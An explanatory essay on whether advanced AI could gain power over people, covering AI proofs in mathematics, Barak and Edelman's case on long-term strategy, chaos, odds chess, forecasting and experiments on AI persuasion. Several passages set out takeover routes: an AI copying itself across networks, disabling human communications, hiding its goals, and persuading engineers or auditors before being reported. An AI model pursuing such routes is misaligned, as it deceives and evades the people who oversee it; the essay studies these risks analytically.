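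Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, has a test whose scores include failures because the problems and the budget are fixed in advance. The test, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and AI systems have to prove or disprove each one in Lean within the budget. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI asks professional mathematicians to contribute unsolved problems from their own research to a separate collection and to rate how notable a solution would be.

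Later in the autumn, the companies claimed results on more famous problems. The table also includes September's Navier–Stokes claim. It draws on reporting by Voss and on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

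| Claim | Announced | Checking reported so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether equations for moving fluids always behave well | 8 September | A Lean proof exists, but it does not match the written paper |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a turning needle can sweep out, holds in every dimension | 26 October | OpenAI released the proof for experts to study |
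| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed speed limit on solving 3-SAT, is false | 26 October | The two people who proposed it were reviewing OpenAI's proof |
| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists mathematically | 26 October | Five physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November |
| VP ≠ VNP: some easily defined expressions have no efficient method of calculation | 23 November | OpenAI and Anthropic each published a Lean proof; no full review by mathematicians is on record |

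A machine check establishes that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to check that it is the theorem the company announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), written by the committee of physicists who examined the proof, describes an example. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

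*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that even the stronger result does not meet the requirements of the prize problem. The official problem statement excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap, which would mean the theory has no massless particles. The post calls OpenAI's announcement extremely misleading. That complaint is serious, but the model did produce a long and difficult proof that passed the committee's tests. The committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

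### Whether the results give anyone power

These achievements are strong evidence for the first premise in mathematics. Some of the problems had been open for decades despite the efforts of many able people, so there was clearly room to do better than they had. The achievements are weaker evidence for the second premise, because a difficult proof may have no practical use. Yang–Mills theory, for example, already gave accurate predictions before the proof. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the proof is a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work.

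Some of the other results might be more useful. In November OpenAI claimed a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in devices from mobile phones to medical scanners. Judging only by how the work grows with the length of the signal, the method would reduce the work for a million samples by a factor of about 4.5. According to Root.cz, the practical benefit depends on how efficiently the method runs on real hardware.

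Physics also has problems that an AI could not solve just by being better at proofs. Vishnu Jejjala, a theorist at Wits University in South Africa, argues in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that Yang–Mills suited AI because the theory was known, a strategy existed and a computer could check each line. Quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, has none of these advantages, and physicists have not agreed on what needs to be proved. Jejjala's colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but he thinks a theory of quantum gravity is highly unlikely soon because experiments can't easily reach the energies needed to test one.

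Jejjala may underrate what AI can do without a fixed target. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because they doubt anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. Root.cz adds that several of the later results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which generalise matrices, so the models may be developing general tools as well as solving isolated problems. Choosing good questions is still easier in mathematics than in physics in one respect, because mathematicians can discover that a question is bad without building equipment such as a particle accelerator.

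### A difference in kind in mathematics and in biology

A system would differ in kind from human mathematicians if it found proofs that no number of them could find in any practical time. The Yang–Mills result is probably not an example. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans" people would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did what a few more outstanding people could have done decades earlier.

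Translating proofs into Lean is a clearer case. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. At 100 lines a day each, nearly 12,000 people trained in Lean would have been needed to keep up. By November the same task took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood, and says it found 96 minor errors in the published papers. The systems pass the numbers test for these deadlines, but at translating and checking known mathematics rather than discovering it.

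The best sign of discovery would be a steady series of solutions, produced with little help from mathematicians' unfinished work, to problems that many strong mathematicians had attacked directly. VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since 1979, could become an example if mathematicians confirm the proofs and find that the ideas are new. Speed also matters. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. However, that effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

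Ideas in biology cannot be checked so quickly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and chemists still have to test a new drug on people to find out whether it works. If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of those years go on laboratory work and trials, a system that thought infinitely fast would reduce the total only to eight years.

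Choosing the right candidates to test would help more, but that need not be a difference in kind either. If one of ten candidate drugs works and each trial takes four years, a system that always chose the right one would finish in four years. Ten teams that each tested one candidate would also finish in four years, at greater cost. Adding people stops being a substitute for choosing well only when there are far too many candidates to test. If eight billion people each tested one molecule a day for a century, they would test about 3 × 10¹⁴ molecules, enough on average to hit a target of about 48 bits by blind search. A 60-bit target would take them nearly 4,000 centuries.

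Chemists already search selectively, so a difference in kind in biology would mean that an AI system repeatedly designed working drugs or organisms after a handful of experiments, where the world's laboratories together had failed after thousands. People would still have to supply the cells and equipment for those experiments and either do the work or let robots do it, whereas a system can write a proof with only a computer.

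## Strategy in an unpredictable world

Nobody can check a strategy as soon as it is written down, the way a mathematician can check a proof. If a company sells its products at a loss for three years to win customers, it won't know until later whether it chose well, and its rivals will react in the meantime. The second premise is true only if great ability still leads to success under these conditions, because an agent whose goals people oppose has to plan against their resistance.

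### Long-term AI against people with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that strategy is where extra intelligence helps least. They accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields, and that someone might even build AI able to plan over years. But they thought the usual story of humans against AI left out the help people would get from AI. Unlike a chess master who faces a program alone, people defending themselves against a hostile AI would have AI of their own to write code, find security flaws and run simulations.

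Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design, a computer program or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as making a country richer over a generation or taking over the world, involves many people over many years, and nobody can be confident that a plan for it will work without carrying it out. They conclude that loss of control requires both a powerful AI with long-term goals and several key fields in which only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. Otherwise people could keep up by relying on short-term AI.

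Barak and Edelman doubt this second condition mainly because they expect extra intelligence to help less as plans reach further ahead. An elaborate weather model far outperforms a simple one for tomorrow, but for a day three months away it does no better than the seasonal average, which anyone can look up. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, advises people to spend their effort on questions that a rule of thumb can't settle but that aren't hopelessly uncertain. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage in a similar middle range. An AI engineer might far outclass a human one, while an AI chief executive might have little or no advantage.

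Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, which the managers can check. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, as with some queen sacrifices in chess. The board would have to follow it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in a world much less predictable than chess, or that a sensible board would agree to one.

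Training a system to plan this way is also hard. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If every step carries a 1 per cent risk of a dead end and the reward comes only after 1,000 steps, about 1 attempt in 23,000 will earn it. Developers can restart a chess game as often as they need to, but not a company. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train agents that write software, though software is a short-term product in Barak and Edelman's sense, because tests can score it quickly.

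### What the test scores of leaders show

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on intelligence than some other work does. As evidence, they reproduce part of a table from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which uses Swedish records. About nine in ten Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took the army's tests, usually at 18. The army scored their reasoning from 1 to 9, and the average was 5.1. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score, based on traits such as perseverance and emotional stability. Barak and Edelman's version of the table omits these leadership scores.

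| Occupation | Reasoning | Leadership | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
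| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in tests like this. Nearly all of them would then have scored 9, which the table rules out. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company* similarly reports that a large company often has more than a hundred employees who outscore its chief executive on qualities associated with managers.

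However, the table is weak evidence about how much intelligence helps a leader. Among chief executives, the average reasoning score rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. The heads of large firms also have the highest leadership scores in the table, so firms may be looking for several qualities at once, as commenters on the essay suggested. If a job needs someone in the top tenth for both reasoning and leadership, the two qualities are unrelated, and firms choose at random among those who qualify, only about 1 in 100 of those hired will be in the top 0.1 per cent for reasoning. (In the Swedish data, the correlation between the two qualities is 0.34.) Cleverer candidates might do the job better, but few of them would have everything else it requires. AI developers are not limited to the combinations of qualities found in people.

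The scale also gives everyone in the top 4 per cent the same score, a 9, so it can't distinguish a very able person from an exceptional one or show what a mind outside the human range would achieve. To measure the returns to intelligence in strategy, researchers would have to compare how well more and less intelligent people do the same job.

### Winning without a long plan

Other replies to Barak and Edelman question the distinction between short-term and long-term work. One reader pointed out that scientists plan far ahead too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the approach would work. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, think mainly about the next quarter. Another commenter suggested that most elaborate planning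 is ordinary short-term reasoning about a distant question. If so, an AI trained only on short tasks might still become a capable long-term planner.

An AI system could also avoid long, intricate plans. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay expects a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning to choose simple plans that use its other strengths, such as breaking into computer networks and copying itself onto as many machines as possible. Small advantages can also add up. If two rivals each make 100 equally important yes-or-no decisions, and one is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, the better one makes more correct decisions in about 74 per cent of such contests. With 1,000 decisions each, that rises to about 99 per cent, although neither rival has to plan beyond the next decision.

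Barak and Edelman can answer that people would use short-term AI for the same decisions. This works if that AI is good enough and people can rely on it, but they may contribute very little themselves. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the arrival of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught program, presumably because the person had nothing left to add.

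A commenter saw the same problem in business. Someone who read all day might get through 1,000 pages of company reports, most of them summaries of other summaries. An AI in charge of Amazon could read the raw records, which the commenter estimated to be about 30 million times as much. If that information improves decisions, a firm run by an AI has an advantage. A human chief executive could have short-term AI systems summarise the records, but those systems would then already have made most of the decisions.

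People might keep the top jobs anyway because others trust them. One commenter expected people with AI advisers to beat an equally capable AI acting alone for this reason, and Barak agreed that voters choose leaders largely for how well the leaders' interests match their own. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a person or work through one. Trust therefore gives people an advantage only if they can tell who is making the decisions.

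### How far ahead anyone can predict

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting on it. Such an intellect would know the future as well as the past. Chaos theory explains why no real intellect could come close. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, two almost identical states soon become very different. Every forecast starts with some error because no instrument is perfect, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially.

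If the error doubles every d days, one that starts at size e grows to e × 2^(t/d) after t days. A forecast that becomes useless once the error reaches size E therefore lasts for:

useful days = d × log₂(E/e)

If errors double every d days, measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast by only d × log₂ k days. The table shows the gain when errors double every two days, a rate chosen for illustration.

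| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of useful forecast |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 |
| A million times | 39.9 |
| A billion times | 59.8 |

A superintelligence with instruments a billion times better than anyone else's would be able to predict about two months further ahead. Physics also limits the instruments' precision, because quantum uncertainty remains even in a perfect measurement, and chaos can magnify it until it has visible effects.

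This argument only partly supports Barak and Edelman, because it limits predictions of particular details, while broad patterns may stay predictable for much longer. Forecasters can't tell whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but they know that July will probably be warmer than January. Kosoy objected that wealth and technology have grown for a long time without settling into random variation, which leaves plenty of room for long-term planning. Barak replied that simple rules capture such trends about as well as complicated ones do. He is probably right about predicting a trend, but taking advantage of one is harder than predicting it. In 1990 it was easy to predict that computers would become cheaper, but much harder to know which company to start.

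A limit on prediction also does not show that humans are close to it. One critic of the argument from chaos imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. Such an AI could not predict everything, but it would still be far ahead of humanity.

### Steering instead of predicting

An agent can achieve a particular result without predicting everything that happens on the way. People cope with weather they can't forecast by building roofs and storing food. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but tries to keep it where the flippers can control it.

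Frequent correction also prevents errors from growing exponentially. In the example above, an agent that takes a new measurement every two days and halves the error each time can keep the error steady indefinitely, without forecasting more than two days ahead. Chaos can help such an agent, because small pushes have large effects. But a single push is not enough to control a chaotic system for long, because an agent that stops measuring soon loses track of what its push has done.

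Rivals can make corrections as well. A government that sees events turning against it can change course, and undoing an opponent's work may take much less intelligence than planning it did. Rivals can also make themselves hard to predict by choosing at random. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will win, lose and draw equally often on average, however intelligent the opponent is. Few real conflicts are like this, because some options are plainly better than others, as in chess, where a player who moved at random would lose quickly.

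So chaos makes it implausible that a superintelligence's secret plan would unfold over years exactly as it foresaw. Chaos matters much less in a contest where both sides watch, act and correct their mistakes. Such a contest favours whichever side notices changes sooner, reacts faster and has more means of acting. AI systems could well notice and react faster than governments, but people would begin with most of the means of acting. An AI system could overcome this disadvantage by preventing people from making further corrections, for example by disabling their communications, and that might need only a short plan.

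### Chess with a handicap

Chess gives a rough measure of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Players conventionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Versions of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero had played more than a million odds games on the website Lichess by December 2025.

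Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a version of Leela trained for odds games and its match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Kaufman's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) gives a result against Fabiano Caruana, a former world championship challenger. The figures for groups of players come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Blitz here means three minutes for each player plus two seconds a move, and bullet is faster.

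| Leela starts without | Speed | Opponent | Leela's share of the points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 83% |
| A knight | Blitz | Caruana | 94% |
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 88% |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 68% |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 75% |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 71% |
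| A queen | Bullet | Nakamura | 50% |

Skill evidently makes up for much of a material handicap, especially when the opponent has little time. According to Kaufman, Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to help him more than it did. Leela Chess Zero calculates that the program missing a rook performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz, but only 2321 in the slow games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2714 would score about 25 per cent against it in blitz and about 91 per cent in slow chess. The 91 per cent is an extrapolation, because no players of that strength took part in the slow games, but it suggests that the best humans could keep their advantage if they had time to think.

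Leela's success depends partly on exploiting human weaknesses. Ordinary chess programs choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, which is little help when perfect replies would already win for the opponent. The grandmaster Sadler explains that in odds games the best moves matter much less than keeping the tension, and that the program often has to make its position even worse to create winning chances. People can also learn to beat a particular version. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost in 30 consecutive games against a version that gave up its queen in return for a knight. A player named Xiong won it.

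*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* warns that the statistics from online games probably favour Leela. A more serious limitation is that Leela's opponents had no help. With an extra knight and an ordinary chess program to consult, even a weak player would almost certainly win every game. Barak and Edelman expect people to be in this position, with more resources and AI of their own. Odds chess therefore shows that a very skilled player can overcome a serious disadvantage against unaided people, particularly when they are short of time, but it gives no reason to expect the same against people with good AI.

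### Forecasting world events

Forecasting tests a skill that strategists need in the real world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think people already forecast such events nearly as well as possible.

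By mid-2026, language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The models were still about 20 per cent behind superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. If the trend continues in a straight line, the models will catch up with them around the middle of 2027.

These results do not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although some critics say they do, because it concerns trained people and the best forecasters were still ahead. Refuting it would require AI systems to have a clear and lasting lead over teams of good forecasters, not just a tie. If the models caught up with the best people and then stopped improving, that would suggest there is little headroom.

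However, a plateau in human performance doesn't always mark the limit of what is possible. Accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at around 40 per cent before AlphaFold raised it to about 90. Geopolitics is harder to predict because the people involved react to events and to each other, and may try to thwart anyone predicting what they will do. A good forecaster also isn't necessarily a good strategist, since someone might accurately predict that a government will fall without knowing how to save it.

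### From hours to years

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates an AI system's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

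METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Testers need plenty of tasks that a system often fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and METR has few that are long enough. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a handful of tasks and on the curve METR fits to the results. A correction to its statistical model in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent systems by up to 20 per cent.

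Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work, would take about seven doublings, or a little over two years at that rate. But such a task is a year's work for one person, with a result that someone can score, and Barak and Edelman would still call it short-term, like designing a bridge. An AI system may also finish it in much less than a year, since the horizon measures how long a person would need.

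METR's results weaken one reason for doubting AI strategists, that systems lose track of a goal after a few steps. We learn much less from them about planning over years, where a strategist gets few attempts, waits a long time for results and faces rivals who may change the rules or bring in allies. Success in games and short tasks is therefore good evidence of how AI would perform in contests that are brief, repeated and easy to score, such as finding security flaws, but weak evidence of how well it could run a country or take one over.

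A better test would be the contest Barak and Edelman imagined between companies run by AI and companies run by people with AI advisers. Companies could try it, but it would take years, and with only a few firms on each side, luck could easily decide the result.

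## Persuasion

An agent could use persuasion to gain resources and permission, or to stop people from resisting its plans. But "superhuman persuasion" can mean at least four things:

- **Shifting a stated opinion.** People answer a survey question differently after a conversation.
- **Changing behaviour at a cost.** People give up money, time or effort.
- **Getting people to act against their own interest.** People do something that leaves them worse off, whether or not they realise it.
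- **Steering a population over time.** Large numbers of people move in a chosen direction and stay there.

The argument about control depends on the third or the fourth. A system gains nothing from a technician who agrees with it but still refuses to hand over a password. It has to get people to give up something that protects them, by persuading either a few people in important positions or so much of the public that governments stop resisting. Bribery could sometimes replace persuasion, because a technician may profit from an act that harms everyone else. It takes no superhuman skill, though the system would need the money first.

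### Opinions

Researchers know most about AI's effect on stated opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, their opinions moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 40 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month.

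In another study from 2025, Lin and colleagues found that AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasively AI systems and skilled humans argued by text message for the same ten positions on British policy. The people they talked to did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the positions, had three weeks' notice and could win a £1,000 prize. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

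| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with a control group | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who opposed the position at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group. Coaching made no statistically significant difference to the debaters' success.

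The effects faded, however. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

AI's lead over people may also depend on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier studies found AI at least as persuasive as people while others found it less persuasive, and attributes much of the variation to context.

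### Why the AI systems won

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' speed and length. It was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also reduced the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more claims persuaded more, whether they were human or AI, and after adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

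These results suggest that the AI systems had more of a human skill, not a new one. In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford had drawn a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. He argued that language models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and that they could be disruptive because they can do so on a huge scale. In 95 seconds, five or six debaters sharing the work could write as many words as the AI, although their paragraphs might not fit together as well. The AI's lead over a well-prepared person may be smaller than the experiment suggests, because the debaters could not paste in text they had written beforehand.

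The tests cover only models available by May 2026, and a more capable system might find methods of persuasion that these models lacked. But the AI's advantage disappears when it writes at human speed, so the advantage is weak evidence that AI persuasion differs in kind from human persuasion.

### Behaviour

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. But when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

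Persuading people to act seems to differ from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had language models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but changed behaviour mainly among those who did.

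In the petition experiments, opponents changed their behaviour least. This matters for whether humans could control a misaligned system, because the system would need cooperation from people who would oppose its goals if they understood them. It could try to avoid that opposition by hiding its goals.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards one of two investment funds, and compared its influence with that of one-sided information cards. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI made people more likely to stake part of a bonus on their choice in finance, but had no significant effect on whether they committed money in public policy or health.

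In the public policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, did not make it significantly more successful. The instruction did raise the share of its replies that contained such tactics from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent.

### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions, each with two options. A persuader argued for one option, which was wrong about half the time. Some persuaders were people paid for succeeding, and the others were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

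| | Claude | Human persuaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz takers chose the option the persuader argued for | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| They did so when that option was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong option | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2 per cent of questions correctly. Claude cost people more of their possible earnings than the human persuaders did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform the human persuaders overall, but it was better at misleading people.

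Results like these make the prediction look less safe than it did in 2025, but they don't refute it, although some critics say they do. The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about trained persuaders. Quiz takers who chose a wrong answer also thought it was right, so they weren't knowingly giving something up. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but changing one's mind about a policy or giving a few pence to charity is not clearly against one's interest. None of these experiments compares AI with trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

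Researchers may never be able to test the prediction fully. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing participants real harm would be unethical, so experiments have to use small stakes. Critics of the prediction also cite suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious, but they don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot or whether a human could have had the same influence.

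### Reasons to expect a low ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that fears about misinformation are exaggerated. His book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that people are good at judging whom to trust and rarely accept claims that conflict with what they already believe. He reasons from evolution that if listening to others had usually harmed the listeners, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have lasted.

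By this reasoning, people are better protected against harmful beliefs than against false ones, since a false belief can be harmless. Human vigilance also evolved to deal with human speakers. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that the training that makes conversational AI useful may also give it features that bypass people's usual defences.

The experiments give both sides some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied. In the quiz, though, people who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became more suspicious, and followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 per cent before. People seem to be much more vigilant when they can recognise a false claim.

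Barak and Edelman give a different reason to doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. They point out that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, has seen how little an intelligence advantage can achieve. The dog is not the best example, because a clever argument can't mislead an animal that can't follow it. But a strong desire can also make an adult ignore a good argument.

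The 2025 experiments support the idea of diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinion about 1.6 points more. If that trend continued, gaining another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power. But developers can also make a model more persuasive without making it larger. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

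Competition could also weaken the effect. Participants in the contest with the debaters heard from one persuader at a time, but voters hear from several sides, each of which could use AI. Competition would do less to protect someone who talks to an AI in private and tells nobody.

Individuals are also hard to predict, for some of the same reasons that long-range forecasts fail. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice on every question, while others followed it on only a tenth of them. A system that persuades well on average may therefore still fail to persuade a particular person.

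### Scale, tailoring and long relationships

AI could make up for small persuasive effects by talking to many more people. A campaign that wanted a 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters in a single week would need about 290,000 canvassers working 40 hours each. A large state could perhaps assemble even that many, but an AI system would need only enough computers. This is the strongest argument that AI persuasion would differ in kind from human persuasion, and it depends more on the number of conversations than on skill.

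Getting voters to talk to an AI would be the harder problem. Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. The conversations would also have to be repeated, because their effect fades. If each one added 13 points and 40 per cent of the total remained a month later, monthly conversations would eventually produce a shift of about 22 points just after each conversation, falling to about 9 before the next. Nobody knows whether effects add up in this way, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

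Tailoring arguments to each person has so far made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments it added 0.4 points on average, even when the models had information about people's initial views, their reasons for those views, and their political and personal backgrounds. An assistant with access to someone's emails and years of private conversations would have far more information, so these results do not rule out a larger effect.

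An AI could gain more influence through a long relationship than through any single conversation. Friends and doctors can persuade people in ways that strangers cannot, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers. The quiz provides a little evidence about repeated contact. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point with each question. But people became significantly less willing to follow it only when it argued for wrong answers. An assistant that gave good advice for years might therefore keep its user's trust and be able to exploit it once, when it mattered most. Ten quiz questions are very weak evidence for this, but the fading effect of one conversation with a stranger doesn't establish a limit on what a trusted assistant could do.

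### Persuading only a few people

An agent might need to persuade only one engineer to copy a file or one official to approve a request, rather than sway the public. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems as possible targets. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a system that approaches 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of persuading at least one, provided nobody interferes.

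But the people the system fails to persuade may report it. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of prompting a report, the system has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. A much better persuader would succeed more often and arouse less suspicion. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of prompting a report, the system would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding before anyone reported it.

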